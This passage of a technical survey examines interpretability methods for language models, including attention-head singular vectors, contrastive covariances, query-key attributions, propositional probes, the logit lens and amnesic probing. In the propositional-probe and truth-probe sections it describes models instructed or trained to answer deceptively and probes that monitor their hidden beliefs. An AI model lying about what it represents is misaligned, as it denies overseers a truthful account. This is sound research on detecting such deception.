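Each term multiplies the first token's component along $u_k$ by the second token's component along $v_k$. The larger $\sigma_k$ is, the more strongly the head responds to that pair of directions. With rotary embeddings, the pairs also depend on the distance between the tokens.

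This algebra doesn't guarantee that the directions mean anything. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, built a small model to test when they do. Its representations were sums of features, which are directions that each stand for one concept. The model had 20 features in 10 dimensions, and the researchers trained a head to attend from tokens with one feature to tokens with another. The trained matrix had one large singular value, and its two singular vectors lined up with the two features. They also proved that the alignment is exact if the features are spread evenly in all directions, and approximate if they overlap little.

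Matching many features at once is harder, because singular vectors are always perpendicular to one another and features need not be. In a larger version with 20 pairs of features, training moved the features until they were nearly perpendicular. In a real model, many components use the same features, so the features may have less freedom to move. Because nobody can observe these features directly, Franco and colleagues tested a prediction that follows from alignment, which is that a few terms of the sum should account for a score. They found this pattern in the language models GPT-2 and Pythia. The evidence is indirect, since a head with a few dominant singular values could show the same pattern even if its singular vectors didn't match features.

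### Contrastive covariances

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a chosen feature and look for the part of a head's query and key vectors that carries it. They train nothing new. For each query vector $q$, they pick a matched key $k_+$, whose token has the same value of the feature as the query's token, and a mismatched key $k_-$, whose token has a different value. Everything else about the two keys should be the same. They then average the products of queries and keys over many examples and subtract:

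$$C^+ = \mathbb E\big[q\,k_+^\top\big] \qquad C^- = \mathbb E\big[q\,k_-^\top\big] \qquad \Delta C = C^+ - C^-$$

Each of these is a square matrix with $d_{\text{head}}$ rows. They call $C^+$ and $C^-$ covariances, though loosely, because they don't subtract the means.

Suppose a head has two dimensions and each token carries two independent values, both $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The query is $(z_1, z_2)$, and the chosen feature is the first value. The matched key is then $(z_1, \tilde z_2)$ and the mismatched key $(-z_1, \tilde z_2)$, where $\tilde z_2$ is random but the same in both. Averaging leaves only the products that are the same every time:

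$$C^+ = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad C^- = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \Delta C = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second value has disappeared, and the only non-zero singular value of $\Delta C$ belongs to the first coordinate. In general, the left singular vectors give the directions that carry the feature in queries, and the right ones give those that carry it in keys. Lee and colleagues estimate the number of dimensions the feature takes up by counting the singular values needed to cover 99% of the sum of their squares. The derivation assumes that the features are independent. If fruits in the examples were usually red, $\Delta C$ for fruit would also pick up colour.

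$\Delta C$ can be large even if the head doesn't respond to the feature. If the keys in the example held the same two values in the opposite order, $\Delta C$ would have its 2 in the top right corner. It would still have one non-zero singular value, but matched and mismatched keys would score the same on average, because the dot product would multiply $z_1$ by the wrong coordinate. The sum of the diagonal entries tests for this, since it equals how much higher matched keys score than mismatched ones in $q^\top k$, on average. Lee and colleagues check this in other ways, by plotting whether queries and keys with the same value line up, and by changing the keys to see whether attention moves.

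### A task with known variables

To test the method where they knew the answer, Lee and colleagues trained single attention heads on a lookup task. The head receives 16 vectors, each containing one of ten labels and the values of two hidden variables. It also receives a selector, which matches one of the 16 vectors on both hidden variables. The head has to attend to that vector and output its label. Each hidden variable is a list of independent numbers, either $\pm 1$ or drawn from a normal distribution, and the list lengths $r_1$ and $r_2$ varied between runs. Most heads reached 99% accuracy.

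The method recovered the length of each list when the two lists together were shorter than the head's query vector. In a 16-dimensional head with $r_1 = 3$, the queries and keys formed eight clusters at the corners of a cube, as expected for three independent signs.

The swaps tested whether the head relied on these directions. Let $V$ hold the right singular vectors for a variable. For the key $k_a$ that the head was attending to and another key $k_b$, Lee and colleagues exchanged only the part that lies along $V$:

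$$\tilde k_a = k_a + VV^\top(k_b - k_a) \qquad \tilde k_b = k_b + VV^\top(k_a - k_b)$$

Swapping the parts of the key for both variables moved all the attention from the original vector to the other one. Swapping the same number of random directions moved much less. This comparison is informative only when the variables leave part of the key unused. As $r_1 + r_2$ approaches $d_{\text{head}}$, swapping random directions also moves more attention, because it replaces almost the whole key.

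The method failed when the two variables together had more dimensions than the head. The head then represented them in overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition, and the method recovered the wrong lengths. This could be a serious limitation, since a real head has perhaps 128 dimensions and may respond to far more features than that. Lee and colleagues leave open how often superposition occurs in real heads.

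Another difficulty was that heads with enough room matched a variable's three independent signs separately rather than as one unit. The method still returned a three-dimensional space for the variable, because the researchers had defined their matched pairs that way.

### Categories and boxes in Llama

Lee and colleagues first studied heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that pick out the items in a list that belong to a requested category, such as fruits. They used 2,000 prompts and the three heads that did this most clearly. For each of five categories (fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries), $\Delta C$ had essentially one dimension. Swapping the keys' components in the resulting five-dimensional space moved attention from items in the requested category to items in another. Swapping five random dimensions moved far less attention. Some attention stayed where it was even after the first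 swap, so these heads probably respond to other features as well.

The second study used texts that put objects in boxes, such as "The apple is in Box O. The banana is in Box Z", followed by a question about where one of the objects is. A model can find the right box by the object's order in the text (the second object is in the second box) or by the object's identity. Lee and colleagues used different pairs to separate the two. For order, they shuffled the same nine objects and always asked about the same one. For identity, they compared each box with the same box in a copy of the text where it held a different object.

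In most of the nine heads examined, order took up two or three dimensions and identity took up nine or ten. Swapping either part moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. The method was also applied to Qwen 3 4B Instruct, with the same kinds of swaps.

Because the score is linear in the query, it can also be divided into contributions from different parts of the query. Lee and colleagues split a query into a part in the order space, a part in the identity space and a remainder, and computed how much each contributed to the score of every box. In one example, the identity part contributed more than the order part, but a sizeable part of the scores came from the remainder. The split depends on which space one removes first, because any overlap between the two is counted as part of that space.

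### Expanding a score into products of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, avoid choosing the features in advance. They work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and they rely on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite each representation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, plus a constant $b$ and an error $e$:

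$$h_i = \sum_f a_f^{(i)}\, d_f + b + e_i$$

Here $d_f$ is the direction of feature $f$ and $a_f^{(i)}$ is how active it is at token $i$. Putting this sum into the query-key score for both tokens gives one term for every pair of features:

$$\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\; s_{ij} = \sum_f \sum_g a_f^{(i)} a_g^{(j)}\; d_f^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_g \;+\; \text{terms with } b \text{ or } e$$

The terms add up exactly to the score. Kamath and colleagues list them by size and call the result query-key attributions. The factor $d_f^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_g$ comes from the trained weights and measures how strongly this head connects feature $f$ in one token with feature $g$ in the other.

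In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked to answer yes or no to whether the colour of a banana is yellow. Kamath and colleagues found that some heads attended from the colour to *banana* when the two matched, and others did so when they clashed. In the first group, which they call concordance heads, the product of the yellow and banana features raised the attention score and the product of the red and banana features lowered it. In the second group, the signs were reversed. The researchers had expected the model to work out a banana's colour first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

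The researchers then weakened a yellow feature and strengthened a red one, changing only the input to these heads' queries. Attention to *banana* fell in the concordance heads and rose in the others, and the model's answer changed from yes to no. The same heads seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

The weights alone, without a dictionary of features, also hinted at this. The eigenvalues of $W_Q^\top W_K$ were mostly positive in the concordance heads and mostly negative in the others. An eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue gets a positive score against itself, so a head with mostly positive eigenvalues tends to favour pairs of similar tokens.

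Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their expansion explains a token's score, while attention weights depend on how that score compares with those of all other tokens. A token may get more attention because something lowered the other tokens' scores, and the researchers have to look for such effects by hand. The error terms also hide part of the computation. In a multiple-choice example, the researchers could explain how heads found the option marked as correct, but errors in the dictionary kept them from fully tracing how the model had marked it.

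### Propositional probes

The methods so far examine one attention head at a time. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) instead derive a bilinear measure from all the computation the model does after processing a text. They wanted to decode complete statements, such as "Greg is a nurse and Laura is a physicist." Simple linear probes can detect the names and occupations, but not who has which occupation.

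Earlier work by Feng and Steinhardt suggested how models keep track of which person has which attribute. A name's representation seemed to contain one part for the name itself and another, the binding vector, that linked it to its attributes. Adding the right difference between binding vectors to the representations made the model swap the people's attributes.

The new method starts by erasing the link between each person and their country. In a text about two people and their countries, Feng and colleagues move the binding vectors of both names to their midpoint and do the same for the countries. The model then gives the correct country a probability of about 0.5, which is chance. Next, they add a small vector $x$ to one name and subtract it from the other, and do the same to the countries with a vector $y$. $F(x,y)$ is the average probability of the correct answer after both changes.

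Changing only the names should not help, because the countries still have no binding vectors that could tell them apart. The effect appears only when $x$ and $y$ fit together, so it shows up in the mixed second derivative:

$$H = \left.\frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial x\,\partial y}\right|_{x=y=0} \qquad\qquad F(x,y) \approx \tfrac12 + x^\top H\, y$$

This has the form of a query-key score, but $H$ summarises how all the later heads and MLP layers together respond to the two changes. The model they used, Tulu 2 13B, has 5,120-dimensional representations, and Feng and colleagues kept only the 50 strongest directions of $H$. With $U$ for these directions on the name side and $S$ for their singular values, their measure of whether two tokens belong together is

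$$d(h_s, h_t) = h_s^\top U S^2 U^\top h_t = (S U^\top h_s)^\top (S U^\top h_t)$$

The last expression shows that the measure applies the same matrix to both tokens, as the structural probe does, even though $H$ has different directions for names and attributes.

The full probe finds the names and attributes with linear probes and assigns each attribute to the name with the highest score. Feng and colleagues fitted it on simple English templates and tested it on short stories and their Spanish translations. Each text gave the country, occupation and favourite food of two people, making six statements. The table compares the probe with asking the model directly. An exact match means the decoded set contains all six true statements and no others. The Jaccard index is the number of statements in both the true and decoded sets, divided by the number in either.

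| Text | Asking: exact match | Jaccard | Probe: exact match | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| English stories | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.78 |
| Templates, told to answer the opposite | 0.07 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| English stories, told to answer the opposite | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories, told to answer the opposite | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
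| Spanish stories, model trained to lie in Spanish | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

On ordinary texts, asking the model works at least as well as using the probe. The probe is better when something makes the model answer wrongly, but it decoded only 9% of texts without a mistake after the model was trained to lie.

The Jaccard figures look better than they are. Feng and colleagues put random guessing near zero, but a probe that found every name and attribute and gave all six attributes to the same person would get three of its six statements right. The true and decoded sets would share three of nine distinct statements, for an index of 0.33. When Feng and colleagues replaced their 50 directions with random ones, the probe scored exactly 0.33 on the templates. The linear probes also limit the result, since the one for food got both foods right in only 58% of the Spanish stories.

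For comparison, Feng and colleagues tried directions that gradient descent had found by searching for successful swaps between two people. With 50 of these directions, the full probe scored only 0.35 on the templates. Part of the difference may come from the weights in $S$, which that version left out. Another test avoids this complication and also favors the directions from $H$. In texts about three people, these directions could swap any two of them, although the method had used only texts about two. The directions from gradient descent failed to swap the second and third. However, the final measure $d$ didn't clearly distinguish the second person from the third, so the probe is not yet reliable for longer lists.

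### Finding a probe inside the weights

In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) search for a probe among the network's own weights. They freeze BERT's weights and learn which ones to set to zero so that the remaining network performs a task. They also train an output layer for the labels. The table compares this method with an MLP probe, using each task's usual score in percent. The last two columns show results for BERT with random weights, either everywhere or everywhere except the word vectors.

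| Task | Probe | Trained BERT | Only word vectors trained | All random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Subnetwork | 93.39 | 87.53 | 71.53 |
| Parts of speech | MLP | 90.25 | 86.53 | 69.16 |
| Dependency parsing | Subnetwork | 86.86 | 54.31 | 39.84 |
| Dependency parsing | MLP | 76.65 | 54.09 | 42.81 |
| Finding names | Subnetwork | 87.94 | 68.09 | 30.83 |
| Finding names | MLP | 84.80 | 69.35 | 53.25 |

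The subnetwork does better than the MLP on the trained BERT in every task, most of all in parsing. Cao and colleagues also describe it as worse at learning a task by itself, but the difference is large only for recognizing names on the fully random network. For parts of speech, the subnetwork learned slightly more than the MLP from both random versions of BERT.

Deleting weights is a form of training. Cao and colleagues mention earlier work in which a network trained to classify photographs learned new tasks through deletions alone. Finding a subnetwork that parses therefore shows that a parser can be made by deleting some of BERT's weights, but it doesn't show that BERT itself parses.

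Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, search for a variable within one attention or MLP layer and train no output layer. They keep only the neurons whose combined output forms a separate cluster for each value of the variable. They then store the output for one example of each value and give a new example the value of the nearest stored output. If the layer computes the variable, this simple rule should classify new examples correctly.

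Lepori and colleagues trained a small transformer to compute $a^2 + b$ modulo 113 and then looked for $b^2$, which the model doesn't need. Linear and MLP probes both recovered $b^2$ with 100% accuracy, because $b$ determines $b^2$. Circuit probing reached only 54.9%, where chance is 50%. In GPT-2 Small, circuit probing found neurons in the attention part of layer 6 that help the model choose between *is* and *are*. Removing them made the model worse at this choice, while removing the same number of other neurons did not. In GPT-2 Medium, they could not find such a circuit for verbs, and they warn against treating a failed search as proof that a model doesn't compute something.

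### The logit lens applies the wrong reader

Using trained weights only helps if they belong to a component that takes in the representation in question. The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, breaks this rule. It takes the representation $h^{(l)}$ after some middle layer $l$ and applies the network's final normalisation and output matrix as if no layers remained:

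$$\hat y^{(l)} = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(h^{(l)})$$

At the last layer, the lens gives the model's actual prediction. At earlier layers, attention heads and an MLP read the representation next, and they may respond to entirely different directions. The lens still often works, because anything an early layer adds in the output matrix's directions can persist to the last layer. It also has no parameters to train, so it cannot memorise labels. But when it fails, one can conclude only that the answer isn't yet in the form the output matrix needs.

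*Steerable but Not Decodable* compares the lens with function vectors on 12 tasks and six models. In 10 of the 72 task-model combinations, adding a function vector made the model perform the task in more than 10% of cases, but the lens had the answer among its top ten guesses at most 10% of the time at every layer. The most striking example is naming capitals with the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, where the function vector worked up to 88.0% of the time and the lens never scored above 5.6%. A version of the lens that first rescales and shifts each dimension did no better in that example.

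MLP probes found the answer in five of the ten cases. For instance, when the chat version of Gemma 2 9B had to name a word's first letter, the lens scored 8.1%, while an MLP probe on layer 38 of 42 scored 91.2%, versus 34.6% with random labels. The representations contained information that the output matrix could not recover.

The gap between steering and the lens is hard to interpret because these lens scores come from runs without the function vector. In steered runs, the later layers may compute an answer that the unsteered runs lack. Adding the vector raised the lens's score on naming colours from 1.2% to 91.8% for the chat version of Mistral.

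The two scores also measure different things. Steering counts as a success if the answer appears anywhere in a short output, usually up to five tokens, whereas the lens has to predict the answer's first token immediately. On capitals in Llama, steering succeeded 88% of the time, but the lens scored no more than 7.8% even in the steered runs. At the last layer the lens should give the model's real prediction, so these scores are difficult to reconcile unless the answer usually came later or began with a different token from the one in the labels. An MLP probe would not have the second problem, because it learns whichever token the labels contain. The study is a good warning against treating the lens as a complete check, but some of its ten cases may not involve hidden information.

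### Choosing the features and the heads

Reading trained weights avoids the question of what a new probe has learned, but somebody still has to supply the features. Lee and colleagues name as a limitation that they have to know what they are looking for before they can form matched and mismatched pairs. Any feature that nobody thinks of stays in the unexplained remainder. Sparse autoencoders propose features automatically, but people still have to interpret them, and the dictionary is itself a trained model with errors. Singular vectors need neither pairs nor a dictionary, but they can be interpreted only to the extent that they align with features.

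One head is also a small part of the network. The 32 heads in a layer of Llama 3.1 8B together have 4,096 query dimensions, as many as the representation, so one head may read information that another does not. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) breaks a model's weights into simpler parts without treating heads as units. In the attention layer it studies most closely, the parts usually span several heads, even for behaviour as simple as attending to the previous token.

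Kamath and colleagues had to change the input to between 3% and 10% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's attention heads to stop it from completing a repeated name, *Aunt Sally*. They suspect that when one head stops attending to the name, later heads make up for it. When they kept the attention weights of all other heads fixed, they needed less than half as many changes.

Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, found that the links between names and family roles were also spread out. When told that Alice has a daughter Beth, who has a daughter Carol, the models relied on a small number of keys and values scattered over many layers. Qin and colleagues replaced some of the values for *Alice* with values from a text about a woman named Daisy. The model still named Beth as Alice's daughter, but now named Daisy as Beth's mother. The two answers depended on different keys and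 values, so an analysis of the heads behind one could have missed those behind the other.

The second derivative in propositional probes includes all later heads, so researchers don't have to choose one, but it doesn't show which head connects a name with its attribute.

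## Whether the network uses what its components could extract

Pimentel and colleagues argue that matching a probe to a component narrows the gap between the information the component could extract and the information the network uses. Critics of probing reply that the gap may still be wide, and that only an intervention can measure it. BERT's own heads scored far below a newly trained head on syntax, so the gap could be wide.

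### Properties that the task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, made a property useless by holding it constant throughout training. The task was natural language inference, in which a network decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The researchers filtered a large collection of sentence pairs down to the 69,652 whose main verbs were both in the past tense. They built one similar set with only singular subjects and another with only singular objects.

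For comparison, they trained the same networks on an equal number of ordinary pairs. They then used a probe to predict the property from each network's sentence vectors, where chance accuracy was 50%.

| Network | Tense: ordinary | constant | Subject number: ordinary | constant | Object number: ordinary | constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 82.4 | 82.2 | 76.6 | 75.7 | 75.5 | 74.4 |
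| Recurrent, average of states | 82.9 | 82.8 | 79.5 | 78.8 | 76.1 | 75.5 |
| Recurrent, last state | 80.4 | 78.4 | 81.5 | 78.9 | 72.7 | 72.8 |

Holding a property constant in the training data made almost no difference to the probe's score. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that all these networks started with. When the averaging network started from random word vectors instead, its tense score fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Even with random vectors, networks trained on ordinary pairs and networks trained on past-tense pairs scored about the same.

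The filter for tense agreed with the probing benchmark's labels only 89% of the time, so it probably let some present-tense sentences through. A second experiment avoids this problem by using artificial strings. A network had to classify whether two strings of *a*s and *b*s began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a *c* into a random half of the strings. The *c* was irrelevant to the answer, but probes detected it with accuracy well above chance. They were less accurate on networks with smaller representations, which suggests that spare capacity lets networks keep irrelevant information.

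The form of the probe doesn't explain these results. In the inference networks, a small classifier with one hidden layer took the two sentence vectors as input, and the probe was also an MLP with one hidden layer. The probe was close in form to the classifier, except that it took one sentence vector instead of two, and it still extracted a property that was of no use for the classifier's task.

### Removing a property from BERT

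Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use by deleting a property from BERT's representations and measuring how much worse the model became at predicting words. They deleted it with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier for the property and removes the directions that the classifier relies on. For a single direction $w$ of length one, the removal is

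$$h' = h - (w^\top h)\,w$$

A new classifier is then trained to predict the property from what remains, and the process repeats until no linear classifier does noticeably better than guessing the most common label.

Deleting directions can damage the network's performance whatever information they carry, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. If that does as much damage, they conclude that there is no evidence that the network uses the information. The table shows the results for BERT's last layer, where each vector has 768 dimensions. Before any removal, word prediction was 94% accurate, because in this version the model could see the word it had to predict.

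| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word prediction: random removal | Property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Fine parts of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
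| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

The phrase boundaries matter most for the dispute because a linear probe detects them well, but deleting them does no harm. The only component after the deletion is the output matrix, so a linear probe is the matched probe, yet it extracts something that the output matrix doesn't depend on. Earlier layers may have already used the boundaries, as Elazar and colleagues suggest.

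Coarse part of speech is the clearest example of information that the network uses. In a second version of the experiment, which hid the word from BERT, removing this information cut BERT's accuracy in predicting determiners such as *the* from 82% to 17%, but nouns only from 43% to 34%. Where BERT had predicted *and* or *of*, it now predicted words like *rotate* and *say*.

The 87-point drop for dependency labels is much weaker evidence than it looks. Removing the labels took away all but 30 of BERT's dimensions, and random removal did nearly as much damage. When the words were hidden, both removals left the same 4.67% accuracy. Elazar and colleagues count dependency labels among the properties that matter for word prediction, but by their own rule the hidden-word results provide no evidence of this.

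They also report that a property's probe accuracy did not correlate with its importance (rank correlation about 0.09). But they tested only six properties, and with so few, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. The number of deleted directions also ranged from 22 to 738, so the drops are not comparable measures of importance. The phrase-boundary result is still enough on its own to show that a network may not use a property that a probe can extract accurately.

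INLP also removes information unrelated to the property, so *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) replaces it with two more targeted methods. Mean projection removes one direction per label, the difference between that label's average vector and the average of the rest. For the 41 dependency labels, it removes 41 directions, compared with 738 for INLP. LEACE also removes linear information about the labels, with stronger theoretical guarantees.

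*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores an edit on completeness $C$, how fully it changes the target property, and selectivity $S$, which here means how well it preserves other properties. The overall score is their harmonic mean, $2CS/(C+S)$, so an edit that does nothing scores zero because it has perfect selectivity but no completeness.

### When the network has a second copy

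Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, describe how an intervention can fail when a representation is made of two identical copies of a sentence's structure. A probe may learn to use only the second copy while the network uses only the first. An edit guided by the probe then changes the second copy, so the network's output stays the same and the researcher wrongly concludes that the network ignores syntax.

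Their remedy is the dropout probe, which loses random inputs during training and so can't depend on one copy alone. A linear example shows why this works. Suppose a representation contains a value $y$ twice and the probe predicts $w_1 y + w_2 y$. Without dropout, any two weights that sum to one are perfect, including 1 and 0. If dropout deletes each input with probability $\alpha$ and enlarges the others to compensate, the expected squared error is

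$$y^2\left[(1 - w_1 - w_2)^2 + \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,(w_1^2 + w_2^2)\right]$$

With $\alpha = 1/2$, the weights 1 and 0 now give a loss of $y^2$. Splitting the weight equally halves that loss, and the optimum, with both weights at 1/3, reduces it to a third. Training therefore pushes the probe to use both copies.

To check that BERT stores syntax redundantly, Tucker and colleagues estimated how much information each half of its vectors contains about a word's depth in the syntax tree. They got 2.2 nats for the first half (a nat is about 1.44 bits), 2.6 for the second, and only 2.7 for the whole vector, which suggests that the halves contain mostly the same information about depth. But the comparison is suggestive at best, because the estimates themselves look too high. An entropy of 2.7 nats corresponds to about 15 equally likely depths, and most words in English sentences are much closer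 to the root than that.

The interventions are better evidence of what the network uses. Tucker and colleagues used ambiguous sentences such as *The man saw the girl and the dog ... tall*, where the gap takes *was* or *were* depending on the parse. They held the probe fixed and adjusted BERT's representation by gradient descent until the probe's output matched one of the parses. They then ran BERT's remaining layers on the edited representation.

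Edits made with ordinary probes trained to predict depth had little effect on BERT's choice of verb, while those made with dropout probes had a much larger effect. Dropout also made the effects larger and more stable in a BERT fine-tuned to answer questions, where earlier work had found no use of syntax. Edits made with dropout probes may change more of the representation, which could explain part of the increase. But edits toward the two parses shifted the answers in opposite directions, which general damage to the representation wouldn't do.

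Dropout made the probes worse at predicting syntax by the usual measures but better at showing what the network used. This is a problem for anyone who chooses probes by accuracy or by extracted bits, including supporters of matched probes. An attention-shaped probe trained in the ordinary way can also rely on just one copy of the syntactic information.

In two models fine-tuned on language inference, no probe shifted the answers by more than one percentage point. In a second test, Tucker and colleagues supplied the correct parse, but one of the models was already 99% accurate, so its unchanged score means little.

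### Deleting one direction

Many researchers delete just the direction that a probe has found for a property. If the network's performance hardly changes, they conclude that it doesn't need the property. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained a new probe after such deletions, and it usually recovered the original probe's accuracy. In a small transformer that tracked how deeply brackets were nested, both probes were 100% accurate. In 58 of 60 combinations of task, architecture and random seed, the new probe's accuracy was within two percentage points of the original's.

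The property was therefore still there, and the size of the drop in performance could not show whether the network needed it. A large drop may only mean that the next component relied on that particular copy.

Jiang then used INLP to delete many directions and compared the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions. The tasks included bracket depth and parity (whether the number of ones so far is odd or even). The networks had four layers and 128-dimensional representations. On parity and a third task, deleting one direction had reduced performance by at most 4.9%. Deleting the larger set eliminated 78% to 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while deleting random directions eliminated less than 4%.

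Most of those nine results come from the last layer, where the outcome is nearly guaranteed. If only normalisation and a linear output layer follow, the network can hardly answer correctly when no linear function can find the answer in its vectors. Many of the deletions were also incomplete. In a recurrent network on parity, a new probe still reached 86% after 100 of the 128 directions had been deleted, although the network had lost 96.5% of its accuracy above chance. By Jiang's own argument, this drop doesn't show what the network would do without the information.

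The bracket results are more informative because they come from earlier layers. Deleting 32 directions from the transformer's first layer reduced its accuracy above chance by 83%, compared with 4% for random directions. In a 160-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on parity, deleting 256 of 768 directions produced a 71% reduction, compared with about 2% for random ones. But in the two pretrained models for which Jiang reports complete figures, only 4 of 16 runs ended with a new probe performing at chance.

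The probe was also most accurate at a different layer from the one where deleting its direction reduced performance most. In the same language model, fine-tuned on brackets, the probe was most accurate at layer 11, but deletion had its largest effect at layer 7, where it reduced performance by 30 percentage points. In a pretrained Mamba model, which has no attention, deletion reduced performance by less than a point at the probe's best layer and by 46 points four layers earlier.

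These deletions have the same limits as the probes they rely on. INLP stops when linear classifiers can no longer predict the property. In the earlier example of two tokens that either agree or differ, a logistic classifier on the two values does no better than guessing from the start, so INLP with that classifier would delete nothing, and an attention head could still compute whether the tokens agree. To test whether a head uses a property, an intervention must remove what the head could extract about it. Critics who trust only interventions therefore still need to decide which reader an intervention is meant to disable. More flexible edits don't settle whether the network uses the property, because a sufficiently flexible alignment map can locate a variable that the network doesn't use.

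### Probe scores and grammatical choices

Researchers can also test the relevance of probes by checking whether their scores predict a model's behaviour. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained syntax probes on 32 language models and compared the probes' scores with the models' grammatical choices. They measured these choices on BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in each pair differ in one point of grammar, such as *donate* or *donates* after *The guests who conceal every waiter*. A model chooses correctly if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

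Neither the structural probe, nor a variant of it with an orthogonal matrix, nor a probe that predicts each word's head from distances significantly predicted a model's overall accuracy on the grammar benchmark BLiMP. After adjustment for sample size, the structural probe's score explained about 5% of the variation in accuracy between models, and the head probe's explained none. Among 13 areas of grammar, the structural probe and its variant significantly predicted accuracy only on the agreement of words such as *himself*, and the head probe did not significantly predict accuracy on any. A control probe for similarity of word meaning also predicted accuracy in one area, irregular word forms, so isolated successes may be accidental.

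Agarwal and colleagues then looked at the links that should matter most. In the example, choosing the right verb depends on connecting *guests* with *donate*. In three of four difficult sets of sentences, the structural probe's result for the relevant link and the model's choice were either both right or both wrong only 40 to 60% of the time for most models, about what we would expect if the two were unrelated. For example, if a probe finds the link in 60% of sentences and the model chooses correctly in 70%, they match 54% of the time by chance.

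The study is strong evidence against using these probes to rank models by grammatical ability. It is weaker evidence about whether models use the syntactic information the probes extract, although Agarwal and colleagues argue that their result "preempts" this causal question. If every model relied on the same syntactic information but differed in how well it knew rare words, probe scores and grammatical choices could be unrelated across models. A probe also has to recover syntactic links as the treebank annotates them, and a model might represent those links differently.

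Agarwal and colleagues also did not test a matched probe. All three of their syntax probes measure distances with one matrix, so their scores are symmetric, unlike an attention head's. They acknowledge that other architectures could give different results. In *The Functional Relevance of Probed Information*, Hanna, Zamparelli and Mareček (2023) found a related failure within models. For subject-verb agreement, the usual probing scores could not identify which words' representations contain information that affects the model's behaviour.

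### What a truth probe shares with the model

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, divided a single probe into parts and tested which parts the model depended on. The probe separates true from false statements in Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google. The model had instructions to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. A sparse autoencoder broke its representations into 16,384 features, each with a direction $d_f$ and an activation $a_f$. With $w$ for the probe's weights, the probe's output is approximately

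$$w^\top h \approx \sum_f a_f\,(w^\top d_f)$$

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, $|w^\top d_f|$, and again by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" responded to a small change in each feature. The top 100 features in the two rankings had 12 in common, compared with fewer than one expected by chance.

They then removed features and counted how often the model's answer changed. Removing 16 shared features changed 13% of answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features high on the probe's list but not on the model's changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The output was always a valid "True" or "False". On statements not used for the ranking, the gap was smaller, at 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for those high only on the probe's list.

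A further comparison used sets of 16 features. The last column gives the relative change in the probe's own output.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Change in probe output |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Shared by both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest effect of a small change | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

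The title is too strong, given the first row. Those features came from the probe and the activations alone, with no information about the model's answers, and removing them had the largest effect. Removing the probe's whole direction also changed 18.1% of answers, so the model does depend on this direction. The failure was in judging a feature's importance by its alignment with the probe, which ignores how active the feature is. All of these results come from one layer of one model.

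*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains why a probe's weights can be a poor guide to an intervention even when the probe is accurate. One common linear probe has the weights

$$w = \Sigma_W^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the two classes' average vectors and $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within the classes. The probe uses the covariance to cancel noise. Suppose the first coordinate is $y + n$ and the second is $n$, where $y$ is the property and $n$ is noise. The weights $(1, -1)$ recover $y$ perfectly, but the classes differ only along $(1, 0)$. Adding the probe's weights to a representation would also change the second coordinate, which contains nothing about $y$.

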